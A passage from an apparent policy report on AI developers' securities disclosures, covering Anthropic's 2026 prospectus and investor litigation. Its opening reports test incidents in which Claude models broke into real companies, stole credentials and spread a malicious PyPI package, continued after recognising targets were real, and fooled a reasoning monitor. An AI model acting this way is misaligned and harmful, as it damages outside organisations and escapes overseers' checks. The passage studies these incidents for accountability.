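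In each case, a Claude model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside testing company's environment gave it access, and it ended up attacking real organisations.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so in four separate runs it attacked a real company with the same name, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it recognised that the system was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's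 infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the application was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's disclosure, outsiders would probably not have learned of these incidents. Securities law does not appear to have prompted the disclosure, since Anthropic was still private in July. Even a listed company might not have had to report the incidents quickly, because the SEC's four-day rule does not cover damage to other organisations' systems.

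The fourth incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its July search and found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September in a long assessment of all four cases. By then, the company had extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

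In its September assessment, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", on the reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation and the fault lay with whoever had left the internet connected. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

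The findings on Mythos 5 were the most worrying. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident and edited what it could see. Making it clearer that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

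Anthropic then built an imitation of the exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits, and tested several models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that these rates might not carry over to the real world, because the imitation really was a simulation.

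These findings closely resemble the ones Larkfield's lawyers were unsure whether to disclose, and Anthropic published them on its website. In the prospectus, it told investors about the break-ins themselves. It said that in one case a model had gained administrator access with a password it found, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. It added that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. That statement comes almost word for word from the September assessment, which also reports the findings of bias and recklessness. Mills's account of the risk factors does not mention the 80% and 30% figures, so the assessment is the better source for an investor who wants to know how often newer models still misbehave.

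Much else in the risk factors was also already public. In August, Anthropic had published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers from its models that included Claude's review of the assessment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted Claude's role in the company's own work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations in which people had tried to use Claude for malicious purposes between December 2025 and August 2026.

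| Subject | What Anthropic told investors in October 2026 | What it had published before |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Anthropic, 30 July: three incidents; Anthropic, 9 September: the fourth, with a new explanation |
| Claude's part in building Claude | Models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its safety research | August risk report: Claude writes a "large majority" of the code added to its products, as Benzinga reported |
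| Limits of safety testing | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Anthropic, August: models may have more hidden abilities, and notice tests more often, than it believes |
| Blackmail | Its own models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail | System card for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| Misuse | Attackers have already used AI in "high-profile cyberattacks" | Anthropic, September: case studies from seven areas of harm |

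On the limits of testing, the earlier documents are more alarming than the general warning in the prospectus, because they show how tests had actually failed. Anthropic wrote in September that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It also tried out new monitoring tools on the records of the incidents. Tools that read a model's written reasoning caught the other cases but would have missed Mythos 5, whose reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated and nobody was coming to harm. (Its other tools did better. A new system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.)

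In the August risk report, Anthropic had also already raised its estimate of one kind of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". It gave the break-ins as a reason, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Such a change is more informative than a standing warning, because readers can see that the company has learned something and whether it now considers the risk higher or lower.

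In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of the incidents or fully answered most of the congressman's questions. One was how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed-off part of a computer where it is supposed to stay. The question concerns the internal use that Anthropic warns about in its prospectus, not the tests by an outside contractor. Mills reports no such count from the risk factors.

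Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges another case besides these four. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain the model's actions. Anthropic left the case out of its September assessment and planned to examine it separately.

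METR's independent investigation may also have been unfinished when the prospectus came out. Anthropic had agreed to an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. If the eight weeks began around the time of the September post, they ended in early November, after the prospectus and about two weeks before the shares began trading.

### What the prospectus added

Investors who had read all this still learned some things from the filing, mostly about money. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. System cards do not usually discuss insurance, but this matters to shareholders, who would bear uninsured losses, and to potential victims, whose claims might go partly unpaid.

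Anthropic also described a conflict between its business and its safety work. It told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that models increasingly build their own successors. He notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. But Anthropic warned that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred", and that a flaw in one model could spread to later ones and become hard to detect or fix.

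The company discloses that it considers a dangerous process necessary for its survival and may not be able to see how fast that process is going. This is more serious than the much-quoted statement about existential risk, but investors have to piece it together from these separate passages.

Anthropic was more exact about the speed in its August risk report. According to Benzinga, the company stated that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Readers can check that estimate against the next one, whereas a warning that acceleration might go unnoticed stays true whatever happens.

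Repeating a known fact in a prospectus also has legal consequences. Unlike a blog post, a registration statement is signed by the company's directors and senior officers, and investors can sue if it misstates or omits a fact that it had to include. But the SEC does not vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

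### Candour or boilerplate

Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning" and thought Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. The best evidence for this view is in the passages where Anthropic reports what its own models have done. It stated that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside networks, when it could have written only that AI systems might do so.

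But Anthropic had an unusually strong incentive to be candid in the filing. The facts were already public, so hiding them from investors would have gained it very little and exposed it to lawsuits, whereas a clear warning can help a company in court. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to repeat bad news. It is harder to tell how it would treat a serious problem that nobody outside the company had heard of. Its posts from the summer are better evidence of that, because when it published them, the affected organisations it had reached had noticed nothing.

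Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, had nearly the opposite impression from Mills. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

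The sentence about "concerns" supports Mowshowitz's point about the grammar. The gap between that sentence and what Hubinger had written a few weeks earlier also supports the charge of playing down the danger, although a head of research can speak for himself in a way that a company cannot. Mowshowitz's criticism about alignment is less convincing. The company states, in dry prose, that models are learning to conceal their objectives and that it may lose its ability to measure this, which is hardly a routine software problem. He also writes that "the parts that count still count", even though prospectuses are mostly repetitive boilerplate.

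Carpenter objects to the style for a different reason. He counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the filing and accused its drafters of euphemism. His best example is the warning about flaws spreading from one model to the next, which concludes that Anthropic's ability to deploy "useful AI models could be adversely affected". This is an absurdly mild description of what might happen to the world if a defect spread undetected through generations of powerful AI systems. But it is quite normal for a risk factor, which has to say how a danger could hurt the company even when it threatens everybody.

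The main criticism from Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, is that Anthropic's prospectus covers harm its products might do to other people only where that harm could cost the company money. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) accepts that the prospectus does its job for investors "with unusual zeal". It lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, but as possible costs to Anthropic. It even treats the company's openness as a risk, warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

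Chakravorti compared the risk factors with a register of 103 AI risks he had assembled in a project with Oxfam. The prospectus mentions over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability in workers who let a machine do the job. Some of his other examples are less convincing as omissions, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing material to help train OpenAI's systems. Anthropic caused neither harm, and it is hard to see why its investors or regulators should expect its filings to mention them.

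As a remedy, he proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to outsiders. It would have to report what has worked in practice, such as who checks the AI's output and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic has an unusual reason to consider the idea because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose. The company must also periodically state how it has served those people. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's disclosures on this have so far described effort more than results.

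Chakravorti and Mowshowitz both wrote about the October version. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic amended the filing soon afterwards, adding its third-quarter results and new text on AI safety.

Investors do not seem to have minded either version much. They bought 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). But the sale is poor evidence that investors do not care about AI safety. Anyone following Anthropic had known about the break-ins since the summer and about its leaders' fears for years, so buyers had already taken both into account when deciding what to pay. A safety problem first revealed in a filing would be a better test of how investors react.

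## Investor lawsuits over risks presented as hypothetical

Investors can sue a company for warning that a problem "could" occur when it knows the problem already has. The two leading cases, against Google's parent company Alphabet and against Facebook (now Meta), concerned routine statements about risk in SEC filings. Neither involved an AI model, but a developer that found a dangerous behaviour in testing and left its risk factors unchanged could face a similar lawsuit.

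### What investors must prove

Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5. The rule does not mention private lawsuits, but the Supreme Court has interpreted the statute behind it as allowing them. Judge Ikuta (2021) lists six elements of a claim in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*. The company must have misstated a material fact, or omitted one whose absence made its statements misleading. It must have acted with scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. The misstatement or omission must be connected with the purchase or sale of a security, and the investor must have relied on it and lost money. Finally, the investor must show that the deception caused the loss (loss causation).

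Few people read quarterly reports before buying shares, but *Basic*, the merger case, lets investors presume reliance. In an efficient market, the share price reflects a company's public statements, so anyone who pays that price relies on them indirectly.

Congress made these suits harder to bring with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Investors must identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness). The claim survives only if the judge finds that inference at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The Act also generally stops investors from demanding the company's documents until the judge rules the complaint sufficient.

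Investors need inside information to write the complaint, but they normally can't use the lawsuit to get it until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. In practice they depend on journalists and whistleblowers, so a lawsuit is more likely to follow the first revelation of a safety problem than to produce it.

### The Google+ flaw

In March 2018 Google's staff discovered a bug in Google+, its social network. Since 2015 the bug had let outside developers collect profile data that users had marked as private, including email addresses, birth dates and relationship status. Google kept only two weeks of access logs. It estimated that the bug had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people, but it could not tell how many developers had misused that data. While investigating, Google also found other security weaknesses.

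Facebook was then in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which also involved outsiders taking users' data. Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and that it "almost guarantees" Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. According to the investors' complaint, Pichai and other executives read the memo in early April and decided to keep the problem secret, while planning to shut down the consumer version of Google+.

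In its quarterly report filed on 23 April, Alphabet referred readers to the risk factors in its last annual report, where it had warned that privacy concerns could damage its reputation, and said there had been "no material changes" to them. It repeated this in July. On 8 October the *Wall Street Journal* published the story, and Alphabet's shares fell by $75.67 over three days. Most of that fall came on 10 October, when technology shares in general dropped sharply.

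Rhode Island, which invests public employees' pensions, sued Alphabet three days after the article appeared. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived part of it. When judges consider whether to dismiss a case, they assume the investors' factual allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether Alphabet had committed fraud.

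Ikuta wrote that a warning of what "could" or "may" occur misleads a reasonable investor if the company knows the risk has already materialised. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug, but she answered that Google's business depended on trust, and that a three-year exposure whose extent Google could not determine indicated serious problems with its security controls. The memo had also described other weaknesses. Alphabet also argued that nobody had lost financial or medical data and that its business had kept growing, but she held that a security failure can be material without any immediate financial effect.

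The memo was also important for scienter, because it showed that executives had faced a clear choice about disclosure. The investors could not say that Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, had read it. But Pichai reported to Page, and they alleged that the two men had approved the shutdown of Google+ together, so the court found it implausible that Page did not know. Alphabet pointed out that the complaint alleged no suspicious share sales by its executives, but the court held that the investors did not need to allege any.

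The investors lost on ten other statements. The court found it too vague to support a claim that Pichai had described a "very robust and strong privacy program" and that other executives had said Google took great care with users' data. Alphabet's head of investor relations had referred callers to the annual report's risk factors, but the court rejected that claim too because she had not said that nothing had changed. The investors also complained that Page and Pichai had skipped a Senate hearing, leaving an empty chair with Google's name on it. The court said that an empty chair "is neither a statement of material fact" nor a misleading omission.

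The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2022. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million, less than two days of its 2023 profit, and the case ended without a trial. Other companies may conclude that the memo did more damage in court than the bug. They can try to avoid a similar lawsuit by disclosing their problems or by discouraging staff from writing such frank memos.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

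The Facebook case went further, because the investors had no comparable memo. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, put a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it and shared their own data and some of their friends'. Kogan's company sold some of this data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica had used data on tens of millions of Facebook users to help Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Facebook privately asked both companies to delete the data, and they said they had.

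In its 2016 annual report, filed in February 2017, Facebook warned that failing to prevent improper access to data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data" and harm its business. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept Facebook users' data and used it in Donald Trump's campaign. Facebook's shares fell almost 7% on the next trading day and nearly 18% within a week, a loss of more than $100 billion in market value.

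Edward Davila, the trial judge, dismissed the investors' case three times, partly because they had not alleged that the misuse was already hurting Facebook's business when it filed the report. The majority in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook Securities Litigation* disagreed in 2023, writing, "Our case law does not require harm to have materialized." Facebook had presented improper access as purely hypothetical after it had happened, which could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much damage would follow.

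Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point, according to Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). He argued that the warnings did not claim that Facebook had avoided significant breaches, and that Alphabet's memo made the earlier case different. The majority replied that the Alphabet ruling rested on the bug itself. Read literally, Facebook's warning supports Bumatay, because it concerns harm to the business, which had not yet occurred. But the majority better describes how people read. If a landlord says the boiler could break down when it broke down the day before, the statement is not false, but the tenant still has good reason to be angry.

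The investors did lose on another statement, a Facebook spokesman's comment to a reporter in March 2017 that the company's investigation had "not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing". Both courts held that the complaint did not support a strong inference of scienter, so the denial to a journalist was harder to challenge than a standard warning in a filing.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. The Justice Department filed a brief arguing that a risk warning can mislead even when harm to the business is not certain. After hearing argument, the justices decided that they should not have taken the case. Their one-sentence opinion in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), issued on 22 November, dismissed it without giving reasons. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but it does not bind courts elsewhere.

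The case went back to Davila, and in 2025 the investors added facts from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. Davila allowed the claim over the risk factors to proceed in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Northern District of California, 2026). Messages among employees supported the allegation that Facebook's leaders knew Cambridge Analytica held more than 40 million profiles. Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through "risk factors buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Davila replied that the whole purpose of these reports is to inform the market.

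The investors asked the court in August 2026 to let them sue on behalf of everyone who had bought Facebook shares between February 2017 and July 2018, according to MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026). The case, by then more than eight years old, has revealed what employees wrote to each other in 2015. Those messages are useful to the investors and as a historical record. But an AI developer would replace its models many times in eight years, so messages revealed that late would probably concern models it no longer used.

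### Where other courts differ

According to A&O Shearman's *United States Supreme Court Grants Certiorari*, Facebook had told the Supreme Court that the appeals courts followed three different rules. In a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit held that a warning about future harm generally does not mislead investors about the present. On Facebook's account, six other circuits require a company to disclose a past event only if it knows that the event will harm its business. The Ninth Circuit requires more disclosure than either rule. The investors denied that the rules really conflicted, and the Sixth Circuit's decision is weak authority because the court chose not to publish it as a precedent.

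Two later decisions by the Second Circuit, which covers New York, are more informative. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, had warned that misjudging demand could leave it with too much inventory. Mondaq's *Potential Liability for Failure to Update Hypothetical Risk Factor Disclosure* reports that in August 2025 the court rejected a claim over this warning in a May 2021 filing but revived claims over the same warning in August and November 2021 filings. By late August 2021, the consequences had "already materialized" and disrupted the business.

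In the second decision, *Smith v. The Gap, Inc* (2026), the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of an investors' suit. Gap's Old Navy stores had begun stocking every women's item in every size in 2021, misjudged what customers would buy and had to sell the surplus at a discount. According to MoFo's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026), a newsletter by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the court considered Gap's warnings generic and common to the whole clothing industry. Gap had also admitted that it had not always predicted customers' preferences accurately, and it had used the same wording before and after the new sizes arrived.

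Under that reasoning, a vague warning can be safer for a company than a specific one. Microsoft and Anthropic have both used the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed", which would fit any company in the business and implies little about what its engineers have recently found. Admitting that something has gone wrong before also helps, and Anthropic did so several times in its prospectus.

After the Alphabet ruling, Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to add a disclaimer that a listed risk may already have materialised. Such a disclaimer reduces the chance of being sued but gives investors no information, since it is equally true whether or not the company has a serious problem.

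Investors often sue where a company has its headquarters. Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic are based in California, and Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington state. Both states are in the Ninth Circuit, so its stricter rule would probably govern most cases against listed developers. SpaceX is based in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit.

### Larkfield in court

Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary developer worth $2 trillion, has its headquarters in California. In March it finds that its model violated explicit prohibitions in four of 1,000 simulated office jobs. In May it reports that its agents "could" take actions users have not authorised, and that its risk factors have not materially changed. In October a newspaper publishes the test results, and Larkfield's shares fall 5%, reducing its market value by $100 billion.

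Anyone who bought shares between May and October and still held them in October can easily show reliance, loss and a connection with a share purchase. Larkfield has plenty to argue about on the other elements.

Larkfield's best defence on falsity is that the risk had not materialised. The Google+ bug exposed real people's data, and Cambridge Analytica misused real profiles, whereas Larkfield's model disobeyed instructions in a simulation designed to provoke it. The outcome may depend on how Larkfield worded its warning. If it said its models "could ignore instructions", it presented something that had already happened as hypothetical. If it said they "could harm customers", no such harm had occurred, and the Facebook ruling does not clearly help investors, because in that case the improper access had at least taken place. Investors could much more easily use a break-in at another company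 during testing, such as those Anthropic reported.

Larkfield would also invoke the safe harbour for forward-looking statements, another part of the 1995 Act. The safe harbour protects a prediction if the company added meaningful warnings or if investors cannot show that the speaker knew the prediction was false (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). But in February 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused this protection to Funko, a maker of collectible figures. Funko had warned that it might fail to manage its inventory, when investors alleged it was already failing. The court reasoned that such a warning suggests the problem has not occurred yet, which is a claim about the present.

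*Forward-Looking Statements* (Jenkins, 2026) relays one blog's objection that nearly every suit over a forecast alleges some undisclosed present fact, so the exception could leave little of the safe harbour. The objection is fair for forecasts but weaker for risk factors, because a company knows whether something has already happened and can easily say so. The Ninth Circuit issued an amended opinion in *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc* (2026) on 2 September, so the February wording may not be final.

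If the investors relied on Larkfield's general assurances instead, they would probably fail. Courts hold that no sensible investor relies on vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. After a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and spilled toxic chemicals, the railway's investors sued over alleged misstatements. Law360's *Mealey's Securities* (2026) reports that the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their suit in March 2026. A statement like "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would not help Larkfield's investors, but the sentence in its annual report, "Our agents work within the limits that customers set", is specific enough to be proved false.

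Larkfield could turn that sentence into an opinion by adding "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned a pharmacy company's stated belief that its contracts with drug makers were lawful, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Saying "we believe our safeguard works" without having tested it would be similar, and saying so after the company's own testers had beaten it would be worse. The Court added that a company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as one junior lawyer's doubts, so leaving out a single researcher's worried memo might not make the opinion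 misleading.

To show materiality, investors could point to the 5% fall, since Ikuta treated the market's reaction as supporting evidence. She also relied on Google's own statements that its business depended on trust. A developer that constantly tells customers and governments that safety is central to its work would find it awkward to argue that a safety failure did not matter to investors.

Scienter would probably decide the case. Courts look mainly at what senior executives knew. If Larkfield's chief executive had received the results and approved the May report, the investors would have a reasonable argument. If the results had stayed with the testers, the investors would need a judge to infer that the executives knew anyway. JD Supra's *February Securities Litigation Brief* explains that the Ninth Circuit made such an inference about Funko because inventory was central to its business.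 Larkfield's business depends at least as much on how its main model behaves. The Second Circuit was less receptive to Gap's investors, who had reports from only two stores.

Even a well-informed chief executive could say that four failures in 1,000 artificial jobs had looked like an ordinary research result. That explanation is quite plausible, and Larkfield wins if the court finds it more convincing than fraud. The law also gives executives a reason to prefer that testers keep bad results to themselves, although deliberately avoiding the facts can count as recklessness.

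Finally, investors must show that the alleged fraud caused the share price to fall. In June 2026 the Second Circuit dismissed a suit against Anavex, a drug developer whose shares had risen on the day the alleged truth came out (Restey and Ganesh, *Second Circuit Expands Loss Causation Pleading Requirements*, 2026). The shares fell later, but only in line with the wider market, and the investor had not shown how the alleged fraud caused the fall (Jones Day, *Second Circuit Holds that Delayed, Market-Tracking Stock Drop Dooms Loss Causation*, 2026).

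This could be a serious obstacle in AI cases. If a newspaper revealed that a developer had hidden its model's ability to break into computers, some traders would see a liability and others an impressive product. If the share price rose, investors would have no claim, no matter how dangerous the model was or how carefully the company had hidden the danger.

### Misleading prospectuses under Section 11

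Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 removes most of these obstacles for people who buy securities sold under a registration statement. Even if everyone acted honestly, the company is liable if that document, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that was needed to avoid misleading readers. Investors do not have to prove scienter or loss causation, and usually not reliance, although the company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the price to fall. Silence is also riskier under Section 11, because the protection that *Macquarie* gave to pure omissions applies to claims under Rule 10b-5(b).

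Section 11 also makes directors, the officers who signed the registration statement and the banks that sold the shares liable, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a personal reason to ask what the testers have found. That may well be the most useful effect of Section 11 for AI safety, since their questions come before the IPO and do not depend on a leak.

Section 11 matters most for SpaceX and Anthropic, which both sold shares to the public in 2026. The safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover IPOs, so neither company could use it to defend its prospectus.

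Section 11 damages depend on the offering price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, so an investor who paid $97 on the first day can claim only the loss below $83. If the shares were worth $70 when investors sued, they could recover at most $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion in total. While the price stays above $83, investors who still hold their shares have essentially no damages to claim, even if the prospectus was misleading.

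Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. The Supreme Court confirmed this rule in 2023 in a case against the software company Slack, and the Second Circuit applied it in March 2026 to notes issued by Barclays, according to MoFo. Tracing is simple while IPO shares are the only ones on the market. It becomes much harder once employees and early investors can sell their older shares, because buyers on the exchange usually cannot tell which kind they bought. Investors must also sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the error, and no later than three years after the offering.

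Under Section 11, the company itself can be liable if its registration statement was untrue when it took effect, even if the company learned of the error only later. Suppose Anthropic's testers find in 2027 that a model already on sale in November 2026 had a serious flaw. If that flaw made something in the prospectus untrue, investors could sue even though nobody at Anthropic had known about it. Investors would have to bring claims about a flaw that first arises in a later model under Rule 10b-5 or over the next offering.

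### Lawsuits about AI so far

Investors already often sue companies over AI. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks class actions, counted 15 AI-related cases in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Most are about money or what a product can do. In June 2025, Apple's investors alleged it had exaggerated how soon it could add advanced AI features to Siri, and Reddit's investors alleged it had played down the traffic it was losing to Google's AI summaries. Oracle's bondholders sued under Section 11 in January 2026, saying the company had not told them how much more it would need to borrow for AI data centres.

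A suit against Microsoft in June 2026 follows the same pattern. *Investors say Microsoft inflated Copilot's success and OpenAI partnership* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that investors accused the company of making overly rosy claims about Copilot, its AI assistant, and its partnership with OpenAI, while hiding weakness in its cloud business. The complaint is about disappointing growth and does not depend on whether Copilot is safe.

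Some cases do concern safety, but they involve self-driving cars and weapons scanners. Tesla's investors sued in August 2025, after a public test of its robotaxis in Austin, alleging that the company had hidden the danger of its self-driving vehicles. In 2024, a federal judge had dismissed an earlier suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving. Investors in Evolv, which makes AI scanners that look for weapons at school and stadium entrances, also sued in 2024, over claims about how well the scanners worked. The allegation that the scanners missed knives and guns probably comes closest to what this report means by a known safety problem.

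No investor lawsuit alleging that a developer found and hid dangerous behaviour in a language model appears to have reached a ruling. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI is private, Anthropic listed only in November 2026, and both companies announced their best-known incidents themselves. A flaw in one model may never move Microsoft's or Amazon's share price enough to interest a law firm paid a percentage of the damages.

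### Board oversight and company records

Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, where any money recovered goes to the company. Under *Caremark*, a Delaware decision from 1996, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. These claims rarely succeed, because poor judgement is not enough to establish a breach.

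Lawsuits accusing directors of poor oversight have gone furthest when a company's central product killed people. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar case over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes ended in a $237.5 million settlement. Model safety is as central to Anthropic as food safety is to Blue Bell, so a board that never asked about test results would be vulnerable to the same kind of suit. A board that received regular safety reports would face much less legal risk, even if it approved a risky launch.

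Meta's shareholders also sued over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations, and originally sought at least $7 billion. The trial began in July 2025 and ended in a settlement after one day of testimony. A Delaware court approved the $190 million deal in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settlement Approval Hearing This Week* (2026) notes that the deal spared Zuckerberg from testifying. His testimony would have been the most valuable part of the trial for anyone hoping to learn what the board had known.

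Shareholders preparing such a case can first ask to see the company's records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they have some credible reason to suspect. They can get documents before writing a complaint, which avoids the problem with Rule 10b-5. The shareholders who sued Boeing's directors had obtained hundreds of thousands of pages this way.

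Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. They can now generally see a fixed list of formal records, including board minutes and the materials that directors received. They can get emails and other informal messages only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has kept no proper minutes. Shareholders of an AI developer should still be able to obtain a slide from a board presentation reporting that a model had deceived its testers, but probably not the testers' own messages about it. If the board papers never mention safety testing, that could itself support a *Caremark* claim.

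The company can also insist on confidentiality, so what shareholders find may become public only if it appears in a later lawsuit. Section 220 covers only companies incorporated in Delaware. Anthropic is one, but Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, and SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

### Mandatory arbitration

A newly listed company may now be able to keep shareholders' securities claims out of court by requiring arbitration, a private process in which a hired decision-maker replaces the judge. For decades the SEC's staff had discouraged companies from going public with a mandatory arbitration clause. On 17 September 2025 the SEC announced that such a clause would no longer affect whether it lets a registration statement take effect. The SEC took no position on whether the clauses are a good idea, and they do not limit its own power to bring cases.

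Arbitration would remove much of what makes these lawsuits informative. Hearings are usually private, and the decisions are rarely published and bind only the parties. An arbitration clause can also forbid class actions, and few shareholders would spend millions of dollars on lawyers and experts to recover a few thousand. If Alphabet's shareholders had been required to arbitrate, the *Wall Street Journal* would still have exposed the Google+ memo, but no court would have ruled publicly that Alphabet's unchanged risk factors could mislead investors, and the Facebook case would have lacked that precedent.

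State law limits companies' use of the new policy. Delaware amended its corporation law in 2025, and most lawyers read the amendment as forbidding these clauses, which would rule them out for Anthropic. Texas has no explicit ban.

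## SEC action against misleading claims about AI

The SEC can win cases that private investors would lose. It does not have to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money, so it could charge a developer even if news of a hidden danger had pushed the share price up. It can demand documents before accusing anyone. It can also act when a company simply leaves out required information, which investors have not been able to do under Rule 10b-5(b) since *Macquarie*.

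The SEC does not always have to prove scienter, because Section 17(a) of the Securities Act lets it charge a company that negligently misled people while offering or selling securities. Developers that pay staff partly in shares are offering securities much of the time. So far, though, the SEC has used these powers mainly against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do.

### From a comment letter to a trial

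SEC scrutiny often begins when staff read a filing. They must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and also review prospectuses before an IPO. If something is unclear or missing, they send a comment letter asking the company to explain or amend the filing. The SEC publishes the letters and replies on EDGAR no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends.

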